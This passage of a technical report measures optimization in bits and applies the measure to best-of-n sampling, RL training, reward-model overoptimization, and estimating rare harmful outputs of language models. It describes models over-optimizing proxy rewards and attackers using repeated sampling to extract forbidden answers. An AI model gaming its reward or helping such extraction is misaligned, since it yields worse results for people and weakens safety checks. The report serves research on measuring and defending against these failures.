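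Reversing the direction also connects the measure to Wentworth's. The distribution that reaches a given expected utility with the smallest KL(r‖p) has probabilities proportional to p(x) × 2^(αu(x)). With a uniform baseline, this is Wentworth's target distribution with the utilities multiplied by α. Wentworth could choose α freely, but here the expected utility the system achieved determines it. Matching the expected utility of the certain middle outcome takes 0.12 bits. Doubling all the utilities halves α and leaves the number of bits unchanged.

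A threshold doesn't account for how bad the excluded results are. One of Wentworth's readers imagined hating a quarter of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible states of the world and liking the rest. Guaranteeing a state that the reader likes takes 0.42 bits of optimization, whether the hated states are slightly annoying or catastrophic. Wentworth considered this a strength, because someone with so large a target doesn't need much optimization to hit it. That is a good answer if the bits are meant to measure rarity, but they don't measure how much was at stake.

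Some theorists use an amount of optimization in their arguments without measuring it in real systems. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an agent's optimizing power by a number k. When k is zero, the baseline is unchanged. As k grows, expected value never falls and probability concentrates on highly valued states. These conditions would still hold if every k were squared, so k can be used to rank two settings by strength but not to measure how much stronger one is.

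*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly treats "optimization pressure" as a setting that controls how far an agent can move from choosing its policies uniformly at random. The agent pursues an imperfect proxy for what people want. Unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the proxy, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, while a sufficiently constrained one does better than the starting level. Optimizing the proxy more can therefore give people less of what they want, and a score calculated from the proxy's utilities would not show this.

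### Whether optimization needs utilities at all

By 2023 Altair had stopped trying to include utilities. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) defines optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering over time, and the ordering doesn't have to be anyone's preference. For example, a probe rolling to the bottom of a crater counts as optimizing if lower positions rank higher.

Altair argues that utilities are for choosing between uncertain prospects. Suppose an agent ranks five states from A, the worst, to E, the best. To choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E, it needs some idea of how much better E is than D. Natural selection involves no such comparison, since mutations occur and some of the organisms that carry them die. The research group Dovetail similarly says on its page *Optimization* that expected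 utility applies only if some part of the system can be identified as the optimizer.

Altair measures progress by subtracting a system's starting score from its final score. A system that moves from the fourth best of eight equally likely states to the second best goes from 1 bit to 2, a gain of 1 bit. Staying in the same state scores zero, and moving to a worse one scores negative. If the baseline stays the same, the gains from successive steps add up to the total gain, the kind of rule MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel left for later. For systems whose state tends to improve anyway, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) subtracts the average gain across many different starting conditions.

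This avoids the counterexample as long as each system follows a single known path. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering isn't enough for comparing agents, because it can't be averaged over time and someone has to decide which moment counts. Judging agents by their highest state favors one that peaks briefly and then collapses, while judging them by their lowest favors one that only prevents decline. Altair replied that only the final state matters, because if an agent cares about having experienced something earlier, its memory of the experience is part of the final state. But someone still has to choose when the final state occurs.

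Chance causes a more serious problem. The essay notes that averaging Altair's bits over the possible results turns optimization into maximizing a numerical reward. The bits then act as a utility function determined by the baseline. In the three-outcome example, the outcomes are worth 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so the gamble has the higher average. An agent that maximized its average bits would take it even though its own utilities favor the certain middle outcome.

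Altair's view therefore works for scoring a result that has already happened, and biologists use functional information similarly. AI systems usually produce different results on different attempts, so comparing them often requires more than an ordering of outcomes. An ordering is enough if one system is at least as likely as the other to reach each level. For example, an even chance of the best or third best outcome beats an even chance of the second or fourth best. Otherwise, the analyst has to supply utilities or choose a threshold. If the threshold is the middle of the three outcomes, the certain middle outcome always succeeds, while an even gamble between the best and worst succeeds half the time. If only the best outcome counts, the gamble still succeeds half the time, but the certain middle outcome never does.

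## Choosing and training language model answers: bits relative to the base model

A language model provides a baseline distribution for its own answers, although nobody can write one down for the world at large. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers can therefore sample from the base model (the model before the selection or training they want to measure) and calculate how likely it was to write any particular answer.

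The ranking usually comes from a program that checks answers or from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

### Keeping the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. Suppose answers never tie. Let v be the probability that a fresh answer from the base model would score at least as well as the kept one. The optimization power is then −ln v nats. Each of the n answers has its own such probability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and v is the smallest of them.

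The optimization power exceeds t only if at least one of those numbers is below e^(−t), which has probability 1 − (1 − e^(−t))ⁿ. Integrating this probability over all t from zero upward gives the average, and substituting u = 1 − e^(−t) simplifies it:

average = ∫₀¹ (1 − uⁿ)/(1 − u) du = ∫₀¹ (1 + u + … + uⁿ⁻¹) du = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

Mathematicians call this sum the harmonic number Hₙ.

The KL divergence takes one more step. Let τ be the share of base-model answers that the kept answer beats. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain, τ falls below a given level x only if all n answers do, which has probability xⁿ. Best-of-n therefore makes an answer at rank τ more likely by a factor of nτⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln τ). The average of ln τ is −1/n, so

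KL(best-of-n‖base) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Average optimization power (bits) | The same, minus 1.44 bits | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4.88 | 3.43 | 2.65 |
| 256 | 8.84 | 7.39 | 6.56 |
| 60,000 | 16.71 | 15.26 | 14.43 |

The 1.44 bits at n = 1 are the average for a random draw, with no selection. Subtracting them gives the amount selection added, 3.43 bits for the best of 16. KL divergence doesn't need this correction. It is lower because best-of-n makes good answers likely without guaranteeing any particular level.

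Redrawing until an answer reaches a set score guarantees at least that score. If one answer in 16 reaches it, this takes 16 draws on average, and Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is exactly 4 bits, the same as the functional information of the threshold. Redrawing makes better use of a limited number of samples than best-of-n does, since its result beats a fresh base-model answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the best of 16. But best-of-n achieves more when the KL divergence is limited. The best of 42 has almost the same KL divergence as redrawing, 3.98 bits, and wins 97.7% of the time.

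### Why the usual formula can be too high

Beirami and colleagues proved that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had commonly treated as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper limit. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and "yes" scores higher. The best of 16 is almost always "yes", but this at most doubles its probability, so the true KL divergence can't exceed 1 bit. The formula gives 2.65 bits for n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. Ties also reduce the average optimization power, which in this example is just under 1 bit for the best of 16 and half a bit for a single draw.

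The formula is accurate when the model rarely gives the same answer twice in n draws. That is a reasonable assumption for essays but not for "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the formula to be quite inaccurate at around 20 samples. Their alternative estimate, which uses the base model's probability of the chosen answer, stayed close to the true value in their tests. Because the formula can only overstate the KL divergence, studies that relied on it made best-of-n look less efficient than it was.

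### Training with a KL budget

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes answers, a program or reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the base model, so that training maximizes

average score − λ × KL(trained‖base)

Here λ is the penalty, in points of score, for each nat of KL divergence. The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, its relative odds rise by a factor of 7.4 when λ is 1 and 55 when λ is 0.5. This is the same exponential weighting that reaches a given expected utility with the least KL divergence.

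If the base model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain in average score is σ√(2 × KL), with KL in nats. Quadrupling the KL divergence therefore doubles the largest possible gain. Choosing the best of 16 answers raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations, and no method with the same KL divergence could raise it by more than 1.92.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives an exact limit on the score gain for a given KL divergence, for any distribution of scores. Researchers can estimate this limit from base-model samples alone, and fewer than 1,000 per prompt were typically enough. Estimates converge more slowly when λ is small, because rare answers with very high scores then make up much of the total. On two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts,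 best-of-n came close to the limit at every n up to 10,000. Two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained much less for the same KL divergence, even with the best settings from an extensive search.

One likely reason is that best-of-n leaves the relative odds of equally good answers unchanged, so none of its KL divergence comes from features that don't affect the score. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights that influence many features at once, so it can change those features too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes to a model raise its KL divergence without raising any score. For example, if a model begins its answers with any of 1,024 equally likely phrases, training it to use the same phrase every time adds 10 bits of KL divergence, even if the answers are no better.

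It is hard to tell from KL divergence alone which changes are wasted. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the largest token-by-token differences between trained and base models come at the start of the answer. Changes there can improve accuracy even when they look like changes of style. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model that had learned to begin its solutions to competition mathematics problems with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other change, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, which was 35% of the improvement from training.

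A small KL divergence is easier to interpret than a large one, because a model that has hardly changed usually can't have gained much. *Closing the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking KL divergence as an early sign of whether training is working. In a successful run on grade-school mathematics, it rose from 0.013 to 0.084, while in a run on harder problems it reached only 0.003 and the model barely changed. Researchers can compare such figures only if they calculate them in the same way. For example, an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens.

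### When the score is only a proxy

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and in 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what happens when answers are optimized too strongly against one. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

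The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the training method. In the best-of-n formula, the gain falls to zero when KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. In the reinforcement learning formula, this happens at about 7.4 times the peak value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

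Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the true score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the true score and the noise in proportion to their variances, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the proxy mostly fails on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers might have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

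Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score, and far more before the score fell again. The paper concludes that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare amounts of optimization between different methods. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the paper warns that this could depend on the settings used.

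*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model. Over-optimization can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

More preference data allows more optimization, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true score is at most about

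σ√(2 × min[K, ln(pM)])

where K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes ln(pM), further optimization has no more information to draw on. Ten times as much data supports only about 3.3 more bits of useful KL divergence.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of M fit the peak gain closely (R² = 0.992), while a straight line in M fit poorly (0.571). The plain logarithm fit nearly as well (0.990), so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

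Averaging several reward models is one remedy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the average score under the true reward approaches its ideal value as the number of reward models grows. They assume that the models' errors cancel out on average. If every reward model scores long answers too high, averaging won't correct that error.

### Extreme scores at almost no cost

Limits such as σ√(2 × KL) assume that very high scores are extremely rare. They do not hold in general for heavy-tailed scores, where the probability of exceeding a high level falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a base model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

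For example, suppose the probability that a score exceeds t is 1/t² for every t above 1, so the average score is 2. Answers scoring more than a million then have a total probability of one in a trillion and an average score of 2 million. Raising their total probability to one in 100,000, without otherwise changing the relative odds of answers, increases the overall average to 22, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002 bits. If scores were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could not raise the average by even a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

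The average is tiny because the model behaves differently so rarely. The extreme answers each have an optimization power of about 40 bits or more, and the change made them 10 million times more likely. A low average KL divergence therefore doesn't rule out strong selection in rare cases.

If the extreme scores come from errors in the proxy, the true quality of the answers need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the ideal trained model gets better without limit as developers relax the KL penalty.

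They tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also suggested light tails. Using the search's best sequence in 1% of answers would take 19 bits and raise the average score by only about 0.02. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so the reassuring theorem may not apply. The alarming theorem shows only that a bad model with a low KL divergence exists, and ordinary training might never find it.

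### Trained models against repeated sampling

When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, researchers can compare training directly with selection. They usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect judge. If a base model solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average, a correct answer is a 6-bit result, and training that makes the model always succeed adds 6 bits.

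*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argued that training of this kind mostly brings out what the base model can already do. The trained models' solutions were ones the base models could already produce, and the range of problems a model could solve often shrank during training. Later results on small open models support this:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved 23.5% of them in a single random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts.
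- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a model with 14 billion parameters raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.
- *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for factual questions. Trained models were well ahead with up to 64 attempts, but the base models had nearly caught up by 256.

Liu (2026) offers an explanation in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. Suppose that algebra solves eight problems out of ten and geometry solves only the other two. A model that picks each method half the time gets 50% on a single attempt. Training it to choose algebra 90% of the time raises this to 74%. But with four attempts per problem, the original model solves 94% and the trained one only 87%, because it now rarely tries geometry. Liu proves that if every method is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 makes the model worse at something.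 The conclusion depends on that assumption, because if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, concentrating on it doesn't make the model worse at any of them.

Training does more than make the base model's most likely answers more common. Zhang and colleagues raised the base model's probabilities to the fourth power, which favors answers that were already likely. This didn't consistently improve results on their competition problems, although it helped a little on easier ones. They then ran the base and trained models together, using the trained model's token wherever the two differed and the base model's tokens elsewhere. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Much of the benefit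 of training therefore came from a small share of the tokens, and didn't require losing as much variety as the trained model had lost.

Some training also produces answers that the base model almost never gives. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a chess puzzle in which a small model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Reinforcement learning made the right move the most likely, though it also raised the probability of a different wrong move.

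*MATH-Beyond* (2025) tests this more systematically, with problems that a base model failed in all of 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning solved a modest share of them. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model solved many more, although the training setups differed. As with the Avida samples, a run of failures gives only a lower bound, here about 8.4 bits with 95% confidence. (Measuring much rarer successes requires methods other than plain sampling.)

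Ordinary reinforcement learning can learn little from such problems, because there is no correct answer to reinforce if every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a training curriculum often improved results with both few and many attempts. On one set of 30 competition problems, a model solved 50.0% within 256 attempts after curriculum training and 46.7% after ordinary training, a difference of one problem.

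The clearest gains over repeated sampling are in tasks with many steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code, use tools, query databases and cross a simulated frozen lake. The trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew. Their individual actions were no better on average, but the trained models recovered better from mistakes. Starting from the same faulty state, the trained model completed 38.5% of coding tasks and the base model 22.9%. The advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the models had only a few turns to finish.

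Zhu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the trained and base models gave to whole sequences of responses on command-line tasks. When the trained model succeeded, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the base model's averaged about 228, which is about 329 bits if the logarithm is natural. Small differences add up over a long task. If training makes each of 20 responses twice as likely, the full sequence becomes about a million times as likely.

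But success was far less improbable for the base model than a 329-bit result, because the base model sometimes succeeded at these tasks too, through other sequences. The figures for single RNA structures overstated rarity in the same way. On the coding tasks that started from a faulty state, the success rate rose from 22.9% to 38.5%, a gain of only 0.75 bits.

### Selection added to a model

All of these figures measure what selection or training added to a base model, not how capable the model is. If a strong base model solves a problem 90% of the time, training can add at most 0.15 bits on that problem. A weak model that solves it once in 1,000 attempts can gain 10 bits and end up no better than the strong one. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger model performed better overall but gained less from optimization. The gold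 scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The prompt also affects how much ability is attributed to the base model and how much to training. Measured by average success rate, the training that Zhang and colleagues studied added 0.95 bits to the ordinary base model, but only 0.55 bits to the same model when they made it begin with "Alright". Both figures are correct, but in the smaller one, the ability that this one word brought out counts as the base model's.

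Beirami and colleagues note that attackers can also use best-of-n, by choosing whichever answer most seriously breaks a model's rules. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who can recognize it needs about 1,000 draws on average, or 10 bits of selection. The bit count is useful for measuring how much protection the model's refusals provide, and it is 0 for a model that always gives the forbidden answer. It doesn't measure how harmful the answer is.

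## Successes too rare to sample: estimating small probabilities for language models and agents

Repeated sampling works well for measuring a base model's success rate when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. But a 100-bit success takes 2¹⁰⁰ attempts on average, and a system that produced and checked a billion answers a second would need about 40 trillion years to make that many.

Much less extreme events can also matter and still be too rare for ordinary testing. If people use a model a billion times a day, a failure with a probability of one in a billion (30 bits) will happen about once a day. A developer who wanted to see it ten times before release, to estimate its rate roughly, would need about ten billion test runs. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate such probabilities from far fewer samples, or to replace them with quantities that are easier to calculate.

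### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the rare event is common, and then corrects for the change. Let p be the baseline distribution, q the distribution that researchers actually sample from, and A the set of successes. Then P(A) is the average, over samples x from q, of

p(x)/q(x) if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

For example, the probability of 20 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin is 2⁻²⁰, or 20 bits. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, about 12% of 20-toss attempts succeed. Each success is weighted by (0.5/0.9)²⁰, about 8 in a million, to correct for the bias, so the average comes to about one in a million, matching 2⁻²⁰. A thousand attempts with the biased coin typically give an estimate within 9% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 145 million attempts to do as well.

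If q misses some of the ways to succeed, the method makes success look rarer than it is and so overstates functional information. Suppose that 20 tails also counts as a success, so the true figure is 19 bits. The biased coin will almost never produce 20 tails, so the estimate will stay at 20 bits.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried importance sampling on small language models with one, two and four layers. They chose a target token and estimated how often it would be a model's top prediction for random strings of tokens. They used eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and scraps of Python code. The configuration space was the set of possible inputs, rather than the set of possible answers as in best-of-n sampling.

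The reference values came from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. The target tokens, picked after these runs, had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, or 17 to 30 bits. The methods being tested could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs each, usually too few for ordinary sampling to find any successes. The reference values are themselves rough at the rare end, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

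One version of importance sampling made tokens that favored the target more likely, treating each position separately. Another searched step by step for whole inputs that favored the target. Both did better than the other methods in the study. The first worked better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

### Extrapolating when no success turns up

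Importance sampling still depends on finding some successes. Wu and Hilton point out that it would fail for a model that computed SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 binary digits, because nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. But treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of the probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 256 bits. Knowing how a system works can therefore let us estimate probabilities that we couldn't estimate by searching for successes. This matters for safety because a model might misbehave only on inputs that testers would never find.

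Their own method of this kind records a model's internal activity on 65,536 random inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This produces 4.3 billion artificial samples, but it relies on the two parts being independent. The method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found a problem with how the same test was scored. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, which corresponds to infinitely many bits. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

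Parulekar and Liu's alternative divides a rare event into less rare steps. It sets rising thresholds between ordinary internal activity and the target, then estimates what share of the cases that reach one threshold also reach the next. Multiplying these shares gives the event's probability, so the bits from each step add up. For example, if there are thirty steps and half the remaining cases pass each one, the event has 30 bits. The estimates were less biased than those of the older extrapolation method, but more scattered from token to token.

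Which method is better depends on which errors are worse. The scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low by 6.7, and one that is ten times too high by only 1.4. Under that rule, the older extrapolation method beats the new one because it mostly overestimates. If errors in both directions count equally on a logarithmic scale, the new method does better. For catastrophic failures, overestimating the probability seems safer, since a low estimate could hide a real danger. But when the probability is used to measure optimization, overestimating it gives too few bits.

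*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses no samples, and its estimates beat random sampling for wide networks with random weights. Training gives language models far more complicated structure, so the result is evidence that the approach can work, but not that it works for language models yet.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Other recent work uses a model's own distribution of answers as the baseline, as best-of-n sampling does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) fixes a prompt and uses importance sampling to estimate how often the model's answer will have some property. The paper tests more than 300 such events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Google's Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

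For the events whose true probabilities were easiest to check (between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹), their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computing needed to set it up. An earlier method, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for harmful answers with probabilities near one in 10,000.

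The estimates are still rough. For GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of repeated estimates were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (4 bits) of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell roughly how rare an event is, but not to detect a difference of 1 or 2 bits between two versions of a model.

These methods estimate functional information directly, because they count every answer that has the property. But with the same amount of computing, an 800-fold saving lets the method measure events only slightly less than 10 bits rarer than ordinary sampling can, which is still far short of 100 bits. The saving might grow for rarer events, but the estimates would become harder to check, because reliable reference values take so many runs of the model.

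### Forecasting from the most vulnerable queries

Some queries are much more likely than others to make a model misbehave. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to predict how a model will behave when it receives many more queries than its developers tested. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows an unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The functional information of that behavior for that query is −log₂ p.

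Jones and colleagues found that the number of bits for the most vulnerable of n queries falls roughly as a power of n. They fit this relationship to the ten most vulnerable queries in a test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the most vulnerable of 100 queries has 20 bits and the most vulnerable of 1,000 has 16. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the bits by 0.8, so the forecast is 12.8 bits for 10,000 queries and 10.2 bits for 100,000. The last figure is a probability of about one in 1,200.

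They tested the forecasts on queries about 19 chemical and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and the pretrained models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten (3.3 bits) of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (5.6 bits), so some forecasts must have been very wrong. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

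These results assume that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would break that assumption.

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues took p to be the probability of one specific answer that contains harmful instructions, because a single pass of the model is enough to calculate it. They acknowledge that this probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions of any kind, which would take repeated sampling to estimate.

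### The code length of a known answer

*Agentic System as Compressor* also uses the probability of a fixed answer, but to score AI agents. Suppose two computers run the same agent on the same task. The first has the correct answer and must send it to the second in as few bits as possible. This takes −log₂ P(answer) bits, plus at most 2. The value of a tool or other component is the average number of bits it removes from the message.

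The calculation is as easy for a 200-bit answer as for a 2-bit one. The paper applies it to several kinds of component:

| Task | Component | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing text written backwards | A tool that reverses text | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |
| Predicting chess moves | A list of legal moves | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move |
| Answering factual questions | Relevant documents | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer |
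| Answering factual questions | Irrelevant documents | 24.5 per answer | 21.5 per answer |
| Filling in parts of proteins | A related protein | 200.7 per sequence | 116.8 per sequence |

A large reduction in bits doesn't necessarily mean that the system has become good at the task. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so choosing among them at random would take about 5 bits per move. Even with the list of legal moves, the small language model in this experiment predicted moves worse than random choice among them.

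The protein task used 100 natural proteins from two families, with 30% of the positions in each hidden. ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences, assigned probabilities to the hidden amino acids. By itself, it needed 200.65 bits per sequence. Adding information from a related protein, the template, reduced this to 143.83 bits. Using the visible positions to determine how much to rely on the template reduced it further, to 116.80 bits. The total reduction was 83.85 bits per sequence, although the template made the result worse for 24 of the 100 proteins.

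### One reference answer and all the good ones

The template made the natural sequences about 2⁸⁴ times more probable, but other sequences might work as well. Let r be the reference answer and A the set of all good answers, including r. Then

−log₂ P(r) = −log₂ P(A) − log₂ [P(r)/P(A)]

The first term on the right is the functional information, with the model's own distribution as the baseline. The second is the number of extra bits needed to pick out r from the other good answers. Because the second term is never negative, the code length of a reference answer is an upper limit on the functional information, though it can be a very loose one. If a model solves a problem half the time but words its solution in a trillion equally likely ways, the functional information is 1 bit and the code length of any particular solution is about 41 bits.

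The bits that a component saves on a reference answer are neither an upper nor a lower bound on the gain in functional information. A component might make the wording of the reference answer more likely without making good answers more common. It might also lead the agent to a different method that works more often, which makes success more likely but the reference answer less likely. The 84-bit saving shows that templates made natural proteins more predictable, but not how much more often the system would produce a working protein. A reference answer is a better substitute for the full set of good answers when the question is short and factual, because there is usually only one good answer, so the 18 bits saved by relevant documents are probably close to a gain in functional information.

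In an experiment with 64 short stories, sending a story word for word took 445.5 bits on average. The researchers then accepted any retelling that kept the characters, conflict, main events and ending, as judged by another language model. This let them send a short summary and the number of a random attempt that turned it into an acceptable story. That took 292 bits when the system tried one summary and 127.5 when it chose from 64 summaries, so more than two thirds of the original code length was unnecessary for conveying the plot. The minimum may be lower still, because the code length was still falling as the system tried more summaries.

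### Where the 375 bits came from

The paper's repair experiment, which produced the 375-bit reduction mentioned earlier, also had more than one correct answer. The task was to generate a protein that had the typical short patterns of the right family and that a standard program would assign to that family. One system generated candidates without feedback, while the other received feedback on which patterns were missing and made repairs. Each had up to 32 attempts per protein. Feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98% and reduced the average code length from 402.99 bits to 27.58.

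If an attempt succeeds, the system only has to identify that attempt, which takes at most 5 bits. If all 32 fail, the system sends the entire natural protein instead, which takes about 1,250 bits. One more bit indicates which kind of message it is. Failures therefore account for about 400 of the 403 bits without feedback (32% of 1,250) and 25 of the 28 bits with it (2% of 1,250).

Nearly all of the 375-bit saving comes from the number of bits needed to send a whole protein after a failure. If sending a whole protein had taken 100 bits, the same improvement in success rate would have saved only about 30. The saving therefore depends on both the success rate and the length of the proteins, and it doesn't estimate or limit the change in functional information.

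The success rates are more useful for that purpose. If all the proteins were equally difficult, success rates of 68% and 98% within 32 attempts would mean success rates of 3.5% and 11.5% per attempt. These are 4.8 bits and 3.1 bits, so feedback was worth about 1.7 bits per attempt. (The earlier figure of half a bit compared success within all 32 attempts.)

The number of bits needed to identify a successful attempt by its number is closely related to functional information. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability P(A), the first success takes 1/P(A) attempts on average, so writing down its number takes roughly −log₂ P(A) bits. But finding that number requires making all those attempts, so this doesn't help when successes are too rare to sample.

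The paper also explains why code lengths need a limit on computation. If the receiving computer can check answers itself, it can make random attempts in a fixed order until one passes, without receiving any message. With unlimited time, the code length is 0 bits even if success takes 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, whereas the functional information is still 100 bits.

### Rare-valid lift

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, proposes a measure that counts all the good outcomes from the start. Rare-valid lift is the proportional increase in the probability of outcomes that would be rare without the system but still meet some standard of validity. Let V be a set of such outcomes, δ its baseline probability and P(V) its probability with the system. Then

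lift = [P(V) − δ] / δ

A system that changes nothing has a lift of 0. One that raises the chance of success from one in 1,024 to one in two has a lift of 511. Adding 1 and taking the logarithm gives

log₂(lift + 1) = −log₂ δ + log₂ P(V)

The first term on the right is the functional information of V. The second is zero if the system always succeeds and negative otherwise. The lift therefore gives the exact functional information when success is certain, and a lower limit when it isn't. In the example, success has 10 bits of functional information and the lift corresponds to 9.

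Chattopadhyay also argues that high lift requires a system to have an accurate internal model of the rare outcomes it could bring about, including the effects of its own actions. But the proof assumes much of this conclusion, because it assumes that a system can't raise the probability of valid outcomes that its model has failed to identify. That assumption doesn't hold for natural selection, which makes rare working molecules more common without any model of them.

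### The GPT-5 calculation

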